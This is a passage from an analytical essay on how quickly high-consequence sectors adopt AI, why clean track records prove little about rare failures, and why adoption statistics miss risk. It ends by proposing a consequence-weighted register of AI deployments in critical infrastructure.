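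Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a system must prove itself in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, which is the most reassuring part of the case. They offer this as an answer to fears about AI that takes instructions too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

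The sepsis tool is awkward evidence for this claim, because hospitals were already using it on patients when researchers found out how badly it performed. The case is better evidence that hospitals should adopt AI slowly than that they do. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

### What critics replied

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay for a large contract and train its staff, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking permission. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for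 clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that even in risky professions most tasks are mundane. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. Malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from going much further. Narayanan and Kapoor also give air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology, as an example of how much institutions can resist change.

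The two surveys may not conflict, since a doctor who uses ChatGPT to look up a drug interaction has used it for a clinical decision without asking for a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how much authority doctors give the chatbot. But the AI Futures Project is right that no hospital required evidence that the chatbot worked before doctors used it, and its point about aggressive adopters matters even more for critical systems. If 95 of 100 grid operators refuse a risky tool, the customers of the other five are still exposed to the risk, even though the average operator is careful.

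In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI might still be unusable in high-assurance settings in 2029, and that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Their recommendation against such control suggests that neither camp trusts slow adoption alone to prevent it.

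Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the thesis in some respects. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about slow diffusion concerns the labour market, and that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. An army in a hurry can also skip some of that process. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do, but also called for serious institutional reforms.

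*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of the argument about slow institutions, but objects that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions, not the technology. This seems right, and it implies that a different institution could adopt the same technology much faster.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has a constant chance p of failing in any hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, a tester who has seen n clean hours can reject that value with 95% confidence. For small p, this gives a simple rule:

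highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | With one system | With 1,000 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | about 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years | about 340 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the second figure to about 4.7 million hours. The last column shows that widespread use speeds up testing, because a thousand copies of a product can gather evidence a thousand times as fast as one. A country has only a handful of missile-warning centres, so systems used there would be among the slowest to build a long record, even though they are among those that need it most.

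Most of those hours would also give little evidence of how a system performs in a crisis, because crises are rare in ordinary operation. If a control-room aid fails in one crisis out of ten, and the grid has one crisis a year, the aid has a 73% chance of getting through a three-year trial without failing in a crisis. To show that an aid fails in fewer than one crisis in ten, the operator would need about 30 crises without a failure, which would take about 30 years. A record from less critical work may contain no crises of the relevant kind.

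Some jobs have no easier version in which to discover a system's failures first. For example, practice at detecting bombers would not have shown that the Thule radar could report the moon as a missile attack.

The proving-ground claim is much stronger for common faults than for rare ones. A robot that takes every instruction literally would misbehave within days, and its owners would notice. But a system can do easy work well for years and still have rare faults.

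Engineers have three good replies to the 340-year figure. The first is that a simulator can run 30 crises in an afternoon, though the simulated crises have to resemble real ones. Epic's internal tests, a kind of simulation, included a clue that was missing on the ward.

Redundancy can also greatly reduce the testing required. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 1,000, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours, and testers can check each system in about four months. However, if 1% of each system's failures come from a fault they share, both fail together about once in 91,000 hours. Showing that shared faults cause less than one failure per million hours again takes three million hours of testing. In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli similarly concluded that testing could not establish the failure rates required of life-critical software,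 and that running several versions side by side didn't solve the problem because nobody could demonstrate that the versions failed independently.

Finally, an operator can grant authority in stages. If people catch nine out of ten errors while a system only gives advice, a system that errs once in 100,000 hours does harm about once in a million hours. Demonstrating that error rate takes about 34 years of error-free operation, or less than two weeks with 1,000 copies running at once, whereas demonstrating one error in a million hours would take a single copy about 340 years. But people check less as they come to trust a system, so the operator has to keep measuring how many errors they catch.

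Better transfer between tasks would help less than it might seem, because evidence of reliability wouldn't transfer with the skill. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate published by Asterisk, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. The researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether it could instead learn from domains where data are plentiful and apply the skill elsewhere. Even if the skill transferred perfectly, an airline would still have to find out how often the system failed in the air.

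Regulators accept human pilots without 340 years of flawless flying because they have decades of records on how thousands of pilots perform, and because one pilot's lapse does not usually recur in every other cockpit on the same day. A newly trained model has no such record, and its errors could recur in every aircraft that uses it.

These replies make careful deployment feasible in many positions, but each takes time and honest testing. The proving-ground claim is therefore best read as describing what a responsible adopter would do, and whether real adopters do it depends on the sector.

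### Six sectors compared

| Sector | Older automation | Trained models | Authority of those models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil aviation | An airliner landed automatically with passengers in 1965 | Regulators were still working out how to approve them in 2025 | Little or none over flight controls |
| Nuclear power | A US plant first installed a fully digital reactor protection system in 2011 | A Californian plant announced an AI tool for searching documents in 2024 | Help with paperwork |
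| Medicine | Pacemakers have long acted without a doctor's approval | The FDA authorised a program in 2018 that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images | Mostly advice, with a few narrow exceptions |
| Electricity grids | Relays have disconnected faulty lines for about a century | Forecasting is in use | Advice, with automatic control still in research |
| Trading | Programs were placing orders by the 1980s | In use, though firms keep the details secret | Can trade without approval, within limits |
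| Defence | SAGE could steer fighters from 1958, and some ship guns could fire by themselves from 1980 | Maven dates from 2017 | Formally advice in targeting |

Whether high-consequence sectors adopt AI early or late depends on what counts as adoption. Civil aviation was among the first sectors to let machines act by themselves, but it has been among the slowest to let trained models do so. Engineers certify flight software by tracing it to written requirements, which is very hard to do for a network that learned its behaviour from examples. Medicine seems to have adopted chatbots quickly but sepsis tools slowly.

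Defence is the most mixed sector. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the US under secretary for research and engineering, has said his department historically under-deployed AI. This is a counterexample to the idea that armed forces always adopt first, and Scharre and Depp found that nuclear systems were lagging too. But Michael's complaint is compatible with early adoption in targeting, because an organisation of three million people can use AI early in a few operations rooms while its offices are slow to adopt it.

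Leaders of the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, want to catch up everywhere. The strategy they published in January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing now counted as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

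The strategy also calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. If one system ran for those 720 hours without failing, testers could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 240 hours. If 1,000 copies did so, they could rule out rates above about 1 in 240,000 hours. The department would have some evidence already, because developers test models before release and a new version may resemble the old one. Still, replacing models every month would make it very hard for any of them to build the kind of record that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

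Much of this adoption will probably be harmless. According to Lawfare, all the department's staff can use its chatbot platform for tasks such as writing documents and doing research. Another project in the strategy develops agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The chatbots will have far more users, but the agents could influence who gets killed. Because the memo is an order, it is strong evidence of pressure to adopt AI but weaker evidence of how fast units have adopted it.

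### Why some adopt early

States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to who suffers from an accident. A reactor accident mostly harms people near the reactor, and the backlash in many countries held the industry back. Organisations are less careful when the harm falls on others. Garment factories, mines and steamboat companies all neglected safety until regulation made the owners bear more of the consequences. An army that hits a school in another country suffers little of the harm directly, which may be one reason why AI has been adopted faster for targeting than for reactor control.

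Organizations lose more by delaying AI adoption when they have rivals. A trading firm whose program reacts a millisecond late can lose the trade, and the Pentagon's strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. A transmission operator has no competitor on its own grid, so it loses much less by waiting another year. The Pentagon's strategy comes close to announcing a haphazard rush to adopt military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign of countries rushing in this way in 2025, but their remark concerned only civilian uses, for which it may still hold.

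Licensing gives someone outside the organisation the power to refuse. An airline's chief executive can't put a trained model in charge of a plane without outside approval, whereas a defence secretary can remove many of the department's own hurdles. Licensing rules can also arrive late. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the European Union's AI Act as slowing high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the relevant obligations. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk AI that is built into a product or serves as its safety component now apply from 2 August 2028, the law firm VdA reports. Older safety laws still apply, and some companies are probably already preparing for the new rules. The act exempts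 systems used only for military purposes, so it would not slow the adoption of AI for targeting even without the delay.

Secrecy affects the evidence about adoption as well as its pace. Outsiders can study a hospital's sepsis tool and publish the results, but they can't study a classified targeting program or a hedge fund's trading model in the same way. The best-documented sectors are therefore also the ones where outsiders can object, so the published evidence probably makes adoption look slower and more careful than it is overall.

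The visibility of errors has a less predictable effect on adoption. Traders can see a loss within seconds and switch the program off, which makes it easier for them to experiment and adopt early. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, which gives companies a reason to hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where companies had less reason for caution because researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms caused. Hidden errors can also speed up adoption, because nobody sees a reason to stop. For example, if no one investigates a strike on the wrong building, people may never learn that a targeting system listed it by mistake.

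Comparing military and civil aviation is a rough way to separate the effect of the technology on adoption from the effect of the institution. In 2023 the US Air Force let trained models fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board, when no trained model flew an airliner. Both are aircraft, and the difference lay mainly in who had to approve the flight and what they stood to gain. But six sectors and one comparison can't show which factor matters most, especially since defence combines rivalry, secrecy, weak outside licensing and harms that often fall on foreigners.

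### Whether "high-consequence" is one category

The systems on Narayanan and Kapoor's list assess defendants, insurance customers and children one at a time. One error by such a system, or by a sepsis alert, can ruin a life, and thousands of errors can do great harm, but no single error can cause a disaster on the scale of a national blackout. Evidence that organisations are slow to use modern AI for these decisions is therefore weak evidence about adoption in missile warning or grid control, where one error can harm millions of people.

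Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write about high-consequence tasks. The task is a better unit of analysis than the sector, since a hospital that uses AI to transcribe its doctors' notes may refuse to let AI set a drug dose. But classifying deployments by task still leaves out how much authority the system has in the task.

The lag in adopting AI seems real, and likely to last, for reactor protection and airliner controls, where licensing is strict and operators suffer from their own accidents. The case for a lag is weakest in trading and military targeting. Grid operators and hospitals are in between, because they are slow to give AI control but much quicker to accept its advice. A grid operator might take ten years to approve automatic control but only a few months to approve an AI system that gives advice, and that system's effective authority could then grow without further approval.

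## What adoption statistics count and what they miss

Official statistics count a grid operator that starts using an AI adviser as one more business that uses AI. The count does not change if its staff stop checking the advice, or if managers later let the system operate switches by itself.

Three US surveys taken within a few weeks of each other at the end of 2025 put AI adoption at about 18%, 41% and 78%. Brown (2026) explains in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that 18% is the share of firms that use AI, and 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs. The 78% figure weights firms by headcount, so a large company that uses AI anywhere adds its whole workforce. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes differences between surveys of firms mostly to measurement.

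### Four measures of adoption

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A corner shop counts as much in this figure as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

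The survey leaves out public administration, railways, the postal service and the central bank, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It therefore misses the armed forces and the Federal Reserve, which runs one of the country's main payment systems. The survey includes private utilities, but it counts a company that operates in more than one sector only in the national total, so the figure for utilities would leave out a large power company with a construction arm.

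Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it switched to a broader question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the effect of the change. About 12% of companies with at least 250 staff reported using AI in September 2025, compared with about 30% by February 2026. The old question was arguably better for judging accident risk at a grid operator, because AI that controlled the grid would have counted under either wording, while an AI email assistant probably counts only under the new one.

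Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order introduced for AI. The share of businesses that don't know whether they use it has since risen to 13.9%, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Some of these businesses may be unable to give a more accurate answer, because vendors don't always tell buyers that a product includes AI.

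Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks businesses with at least 10 employees which AI technologies they use from a list that includes speech recognition and machine learning. In 2025, 19.95% used at least one, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The survey includes energy and water companies but leaves out banks, hospitals and public administration.

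The Anthropic Economic Index counts sessions with Claude and uses Claude to classify samples of them. It does not give an overall adoption rate. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted chat sessions into more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations were the most common, at 17%. The index includes traffic from software that calls Claude automatically only if that traffic goes directly through Anthropic. It probably misses military use, because Palantir has offered Claude to US defence agencies through Amazon's cloud since 2024.

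The index grades autonomy from 1 to 5, but the grade measures how much Claude decides for itself while producing something, so building a video game scores high and doing a calculation scores low. If an engineer asked Claude to calculate a setting for a protective relay and entered the answer unchecked, the session would get a low grade even though a mistake could disconnect a power line.

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide, and 31.3% in the US, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, which it adjusts for differences between countries. The measure covers soldiers and civil servants in principle, but it leaves out every kind of AI that isn't generative. It also misses systems that run without a user, because it counts people.

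### Ten grid operators

Suppose ten American grid operators, each with 2,000 staff and no previous use of AI, hand control of their networks to AI on the same day. Together they employ 20,000 of roughly 160 million American workers, so an employment-weighted adoption rate would rise by about 0.01 percentage points, which would disappear when the rate was rounded to one decimal place. A supermarket chain that gave 20,000 employees a chatbot would raise the rate by the same amount.

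| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure | Effect of the ten operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census survey | Employers | 24.6% (autumn 2026) | About 0.0002 points |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | Workers at firms that use AI | 32% (winter 2025–26) | About 0.01 points |
| Eurostat | Businesses with at least 10 staff | 20% (2025) | About 0.0006 points, if they were in the EU |
| Anthropic | Claude sessions | No overall rate | None, unless they used Claude directly through Anthropic |
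| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 | 17.8% (early 2026) | None, because the controllers are not people |

Even the largest of these effects would probably be zero in practice, because a utility with 2,000 staff almost certainly uses AI somewhere already and would answer yes both before and after the change.

The Census survey might miss all ten operators. It samples about 1.2 million businesses a year, roughly one in five, and they don't have to reply. If a quarter of those sampled replied, there would be a 60% chance that none of the operators took part that year.

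Adoption statistics can miss a deployment entirely, as the Census survey misses all AI used by the armed forces. Extending the survey to the Department of Defense would fix that omission, but the department would count as one employer that uses AI, whether the AI ranked missile warnings or typed up minutes. Even a complete count would ignore how serious a failure in each deployment would be. Weighting employers by staff numbers is a poor substitute for measuring this, because a warning centre may have fewer employees than a department store.

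Adoption figures also don't record how much authority AI systems have. A complete list of AI in grid control rooms, weighted by how many people each grid serves, could still count a program that suggests opening a breaker the same as one that opens it. Some surveys collect more detail without solving this problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how often firms use AI, what they spend on it and how important AI tools are to them. But a tool that is vital to a company's sales can still be harmless to everyone else.

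### Whether the error has a direction

Adoption statistics can understate or overstate the danger. They leave out the armed forces, and secrecy hides some AI use elsewhere. They also count a utility as critical infrastructure that uses AI even if its only AI is an email assistant.

The same survey can overstate how many organizations let AI control equipment and miss some of those that do. Suppose that 60 of 100 utilities say they use AI. In 59 of them it drafts emails and forecasts demand, and in one it controls equipment. Three of the other 40 own controllers that contain a trained model without knowing it. The true share of utilities with AI in control is 4%, so treating the 60% as a measure of exposure would overstate it by a factor of 15. But a regulator who inspected only the 60 utilities that reported using AI would find just one of the four where it controls equipment.

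Adoption statistics can't be corrected with a single multiplier, because the size and direction of their error depend on the sector. They probably understate dangerous uses most in nuclear command and military targeting, which business surveys don't cover at all. They seem more likely to overstate dangerous uses in civil infrastructure, where most known uses are in offices or give advice. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because a rise in adoption may consist entirely of office chatbots, and a dangerous deployment may not change the rate.

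### What these statistics are for

Economists can reasonably reply that adoption statistics aren't meant to measure accident risk. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* describes a survey meant to provide timely data on the economy. For someone studying jobs or productivity, 20 million office workers matter far more than ten control rooms, and it makes sense to give equal firms or workers equal weight.

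The Census survey also seems to track firms' AI use well. In early 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, and roughly that share turned out to be using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The publishers of adoption statistics don't claim too much either. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* acknowledges that no single metric, including its own, is perfect.

This defence is convincing, and the mistake lies with anyone who treats a low adoption rate as evidence that a catastrophic accident is unlikely. Adoption figures still have one use in judging that risk, because a supplier can become critical simply by having many customers. To make them useful in this way, the Census Bureau would need to add a question about whose AI each business uses. The answers could show how many firms a single faulty update might affect.

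### Sources that come closer

In 2024 Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked better questions, covering individual uses of AI as well as adoption. Of the roughly 120 firms they surveyed, 75% already used AI. The firms rated 16% of these uses as highly material and 62% as low in materiality. They said 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

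The most important uses are those that are both highly material and fully autonomous. The separate percentages for each trait aren't enough to calculate how many there are, because the overlap could be anything from zero to 2% of all uses. Regulators who hold the individual answers can count these uses directly.

The firms also rated materiality themselves, and a use that seems minor to a firm can be important to the market. The mutual fund whose selling program helped set off the 2010 flash crash might well have rated the program as routine. The ratings are also less dependable because 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey's strongest evidence is on shared suppliers. When firms were asked to name their suppliers, the three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of those named.

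US federal agencies publish inventories that list each use of AI separately, even a chatbot at a small agency. They must also mark a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The inventories can cover some critical systems, since a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, runs most of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest. But they leave out most American infrastructure, because private companies own it, and military uses such as missile warning, because the Department of Defense is exempt.

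The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but companies that supply AI safety components for critical infrastructure (electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic or digital infrastructure) must register them with national authorities instead. The database will be less useful to researchers without these systems, though leaving them out is reasonable if publication would help attackers.

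A bigger gap is that the supplier registers a product, but the utility that installs it doesn't have to register its use, so one entry could represent a single pumping station or 500. The act also defines a safety component narrowly, as something that protects infrastructure but isn't necessary for it to function. A model that forecasts demand would probably fall outside that definition, even if operators relied on it to decide how much reserve to hold. The relevant obligations don't apply until December 2027.

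Incident databases record harm that has already happened, so they avoid some of these guesses about importance. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. A chatbot that insults a customer can make the news, while a control-room assistant that hides an alarm for ten minutes probably won't if nothing breaks. The number of entries also grows as more people use AI and more journalists cover it, so it is partly another measure of how widely AI is used.

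Official reporting could fill part of this gap, depending on how lawmakers define an incident. The AI Act will require suppliers to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Spain's 2025 blackout was serious, but engineers restored power in 16 hours, so a similar event caused by AI might not count as irreversible. It might have to qualify under another part of the definition, such as the one covering deaths.

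Aviation has a better way to track near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Control-room staff could report AI errors in the same way, including the ones they caught in time.

### A register weighted by consequence

A better measure would start with critical functions, such as balancing a grid or settling payments, and identify which AI systems could affect each one. A register of these functions could take some of its fields from Stix and colleagues, who use deployment context, affordances and permissions to assess loss of control. To cover accidents, it would also need to record how quickly people could respond and what would happen if they didn't. The two entries here are invented.

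| Field | Alarm assistant | Voltage controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Summarises alarms for a grid serving 10 million people | Keeps the voltage stable around one large city |
| Authority | Gives advice, with 60 summaries an hour for each operator | Closed-loop control |
| Time to intervene | About 30 minutes | About 5 seconds |
| Fallback | Full alarm list on a separate screen, tested monthly | Older fixed-rule controller, untested for two years |
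| Shared supplier | The same model serves 40 utilities | None known |

The authority field includes the number of summaries because an operator who receives one a minute can't check many of them. Results from drills with planted errors would be an even better measure of how well operators catch mistakes.

The exposure formula needs the chance that a failure does harm. An analyst could estimate that chance in steps:

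expected annual harm = dangerous errors per year × share people miss × share the fallback fails to contain × harm

| Guess | Alarm assistant | Voltage controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous errors per year | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Share that people miss | 20% | 100% |
| Share the fallback fails to contain | 1% | 1% |
| Harm | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $3 million |

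The controller makes far fewer dangerous errors, but people catch none of them because nobody could react within five seconds. The alarm assistant still seems nearly seven times as dangerous, so a regulator with time for only one inspection would inspect the alarm assistant.

That ranking depends on guesses. If the controller's fallback fails one time in 10 instead of one in 100, its expected annual harm rises to $30 million and it becomes the more dangerous system. Nobody has tested the fallback for two years, so there is little reason to prefer either figure. Thirty successful tests in realistic conditions would nearly rule out a failure rate of one in 10, but ruling out one in 100 would take about 300.

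Small errors also multiply. If each of the three probability guesses for the assistant could be three times too high or too low, its expected harm could be from about $0.7 million to $540 million a year. The controller has only two uncertain guesses, so its range is $0.3 million to $27 million. The ranges overlap between $0.7 million and $27 million, even though this calculation treats the amount of harm as known.

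Scoring entries separately also hides the suppliers they have in common. If all 40 utilities that use the alarm assistant have the same score, their combined expected harm is $800 million a year. But a single faulty update could do more damage than the separate scores imply, because utilities that failed together couldn't send one another power or repair crews. The register should also group entries by supplier.

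A regulator could avoid much of the guesswork by using the recorded facts directly instead of calculating a score. For example, it could flag every system that acts faster than people can respond and has a fallback that nobody has tested in the past year. This rule would flag the voltage controller despite its lower score, and the operator could remove the flag by testing the fallback. It would miss the alarm assistant, so the regulator would need a second rule for advisory tools, such as requiring operators to catch a minimum share of planted errors.

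These rules are cruder than estimates of expected harm and can't show whether total risk is rising or falling. They still seem the better place to start, because an inspector can check the facts they depend on. The scores would become more useful as drills and near-miss reports replaced guesses. Each entry should also describe the system the AI replaced, since an AI with a poor score may still be an improvement.

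### Secrecy and security

A register of control rooms with fast AI and untested fallbacks would be very useful to an attacker, which is a strong argument against publishing it. Intruders could also steal a secret register, so even creating one requires care. National authorities could keep entries for different sectors on separate systems and leave out technical details that inspectors don't need. They could publish totals, such as the number of closed-loop systems in electricity grids and how many have passed a recent fallback test.

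Even totals can reveal too much when they cover only a few sites. The Census Bureau rounds some figures and withholds others so that readers can't identify a business. But rounding would not hide what one missile-warning centre was doing in a country that had only two.

Operators may also have reasons to give misleading answers. If answering "closed-loop control" brings an expensive inspection, a utility could say that the same system only advises staff, even if they approve its advice without checking it. Trading firms would worry about revealing their methods to competitors. Keeping answers confidential would help more with the trading firms' worry than with the utility's misreporting, which inspectors would have to address by visiting some control rooms and watching what staff do with the advice.

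The armed forces will probably refuse to join any civilian register, and a rival that learned of a weakness in a warning system might exploit it. But secrecy doesn't have to prevent outside scrutiny. Congress's auditor publicly criticised NORAD's missile-warning computers in 1981, during the Cold War. Auditors with security clearance could review the AI used in missile warning today and publish how many systems they examined, how many only gave advice, and whether officers could still see sensor data that no AI had processed.
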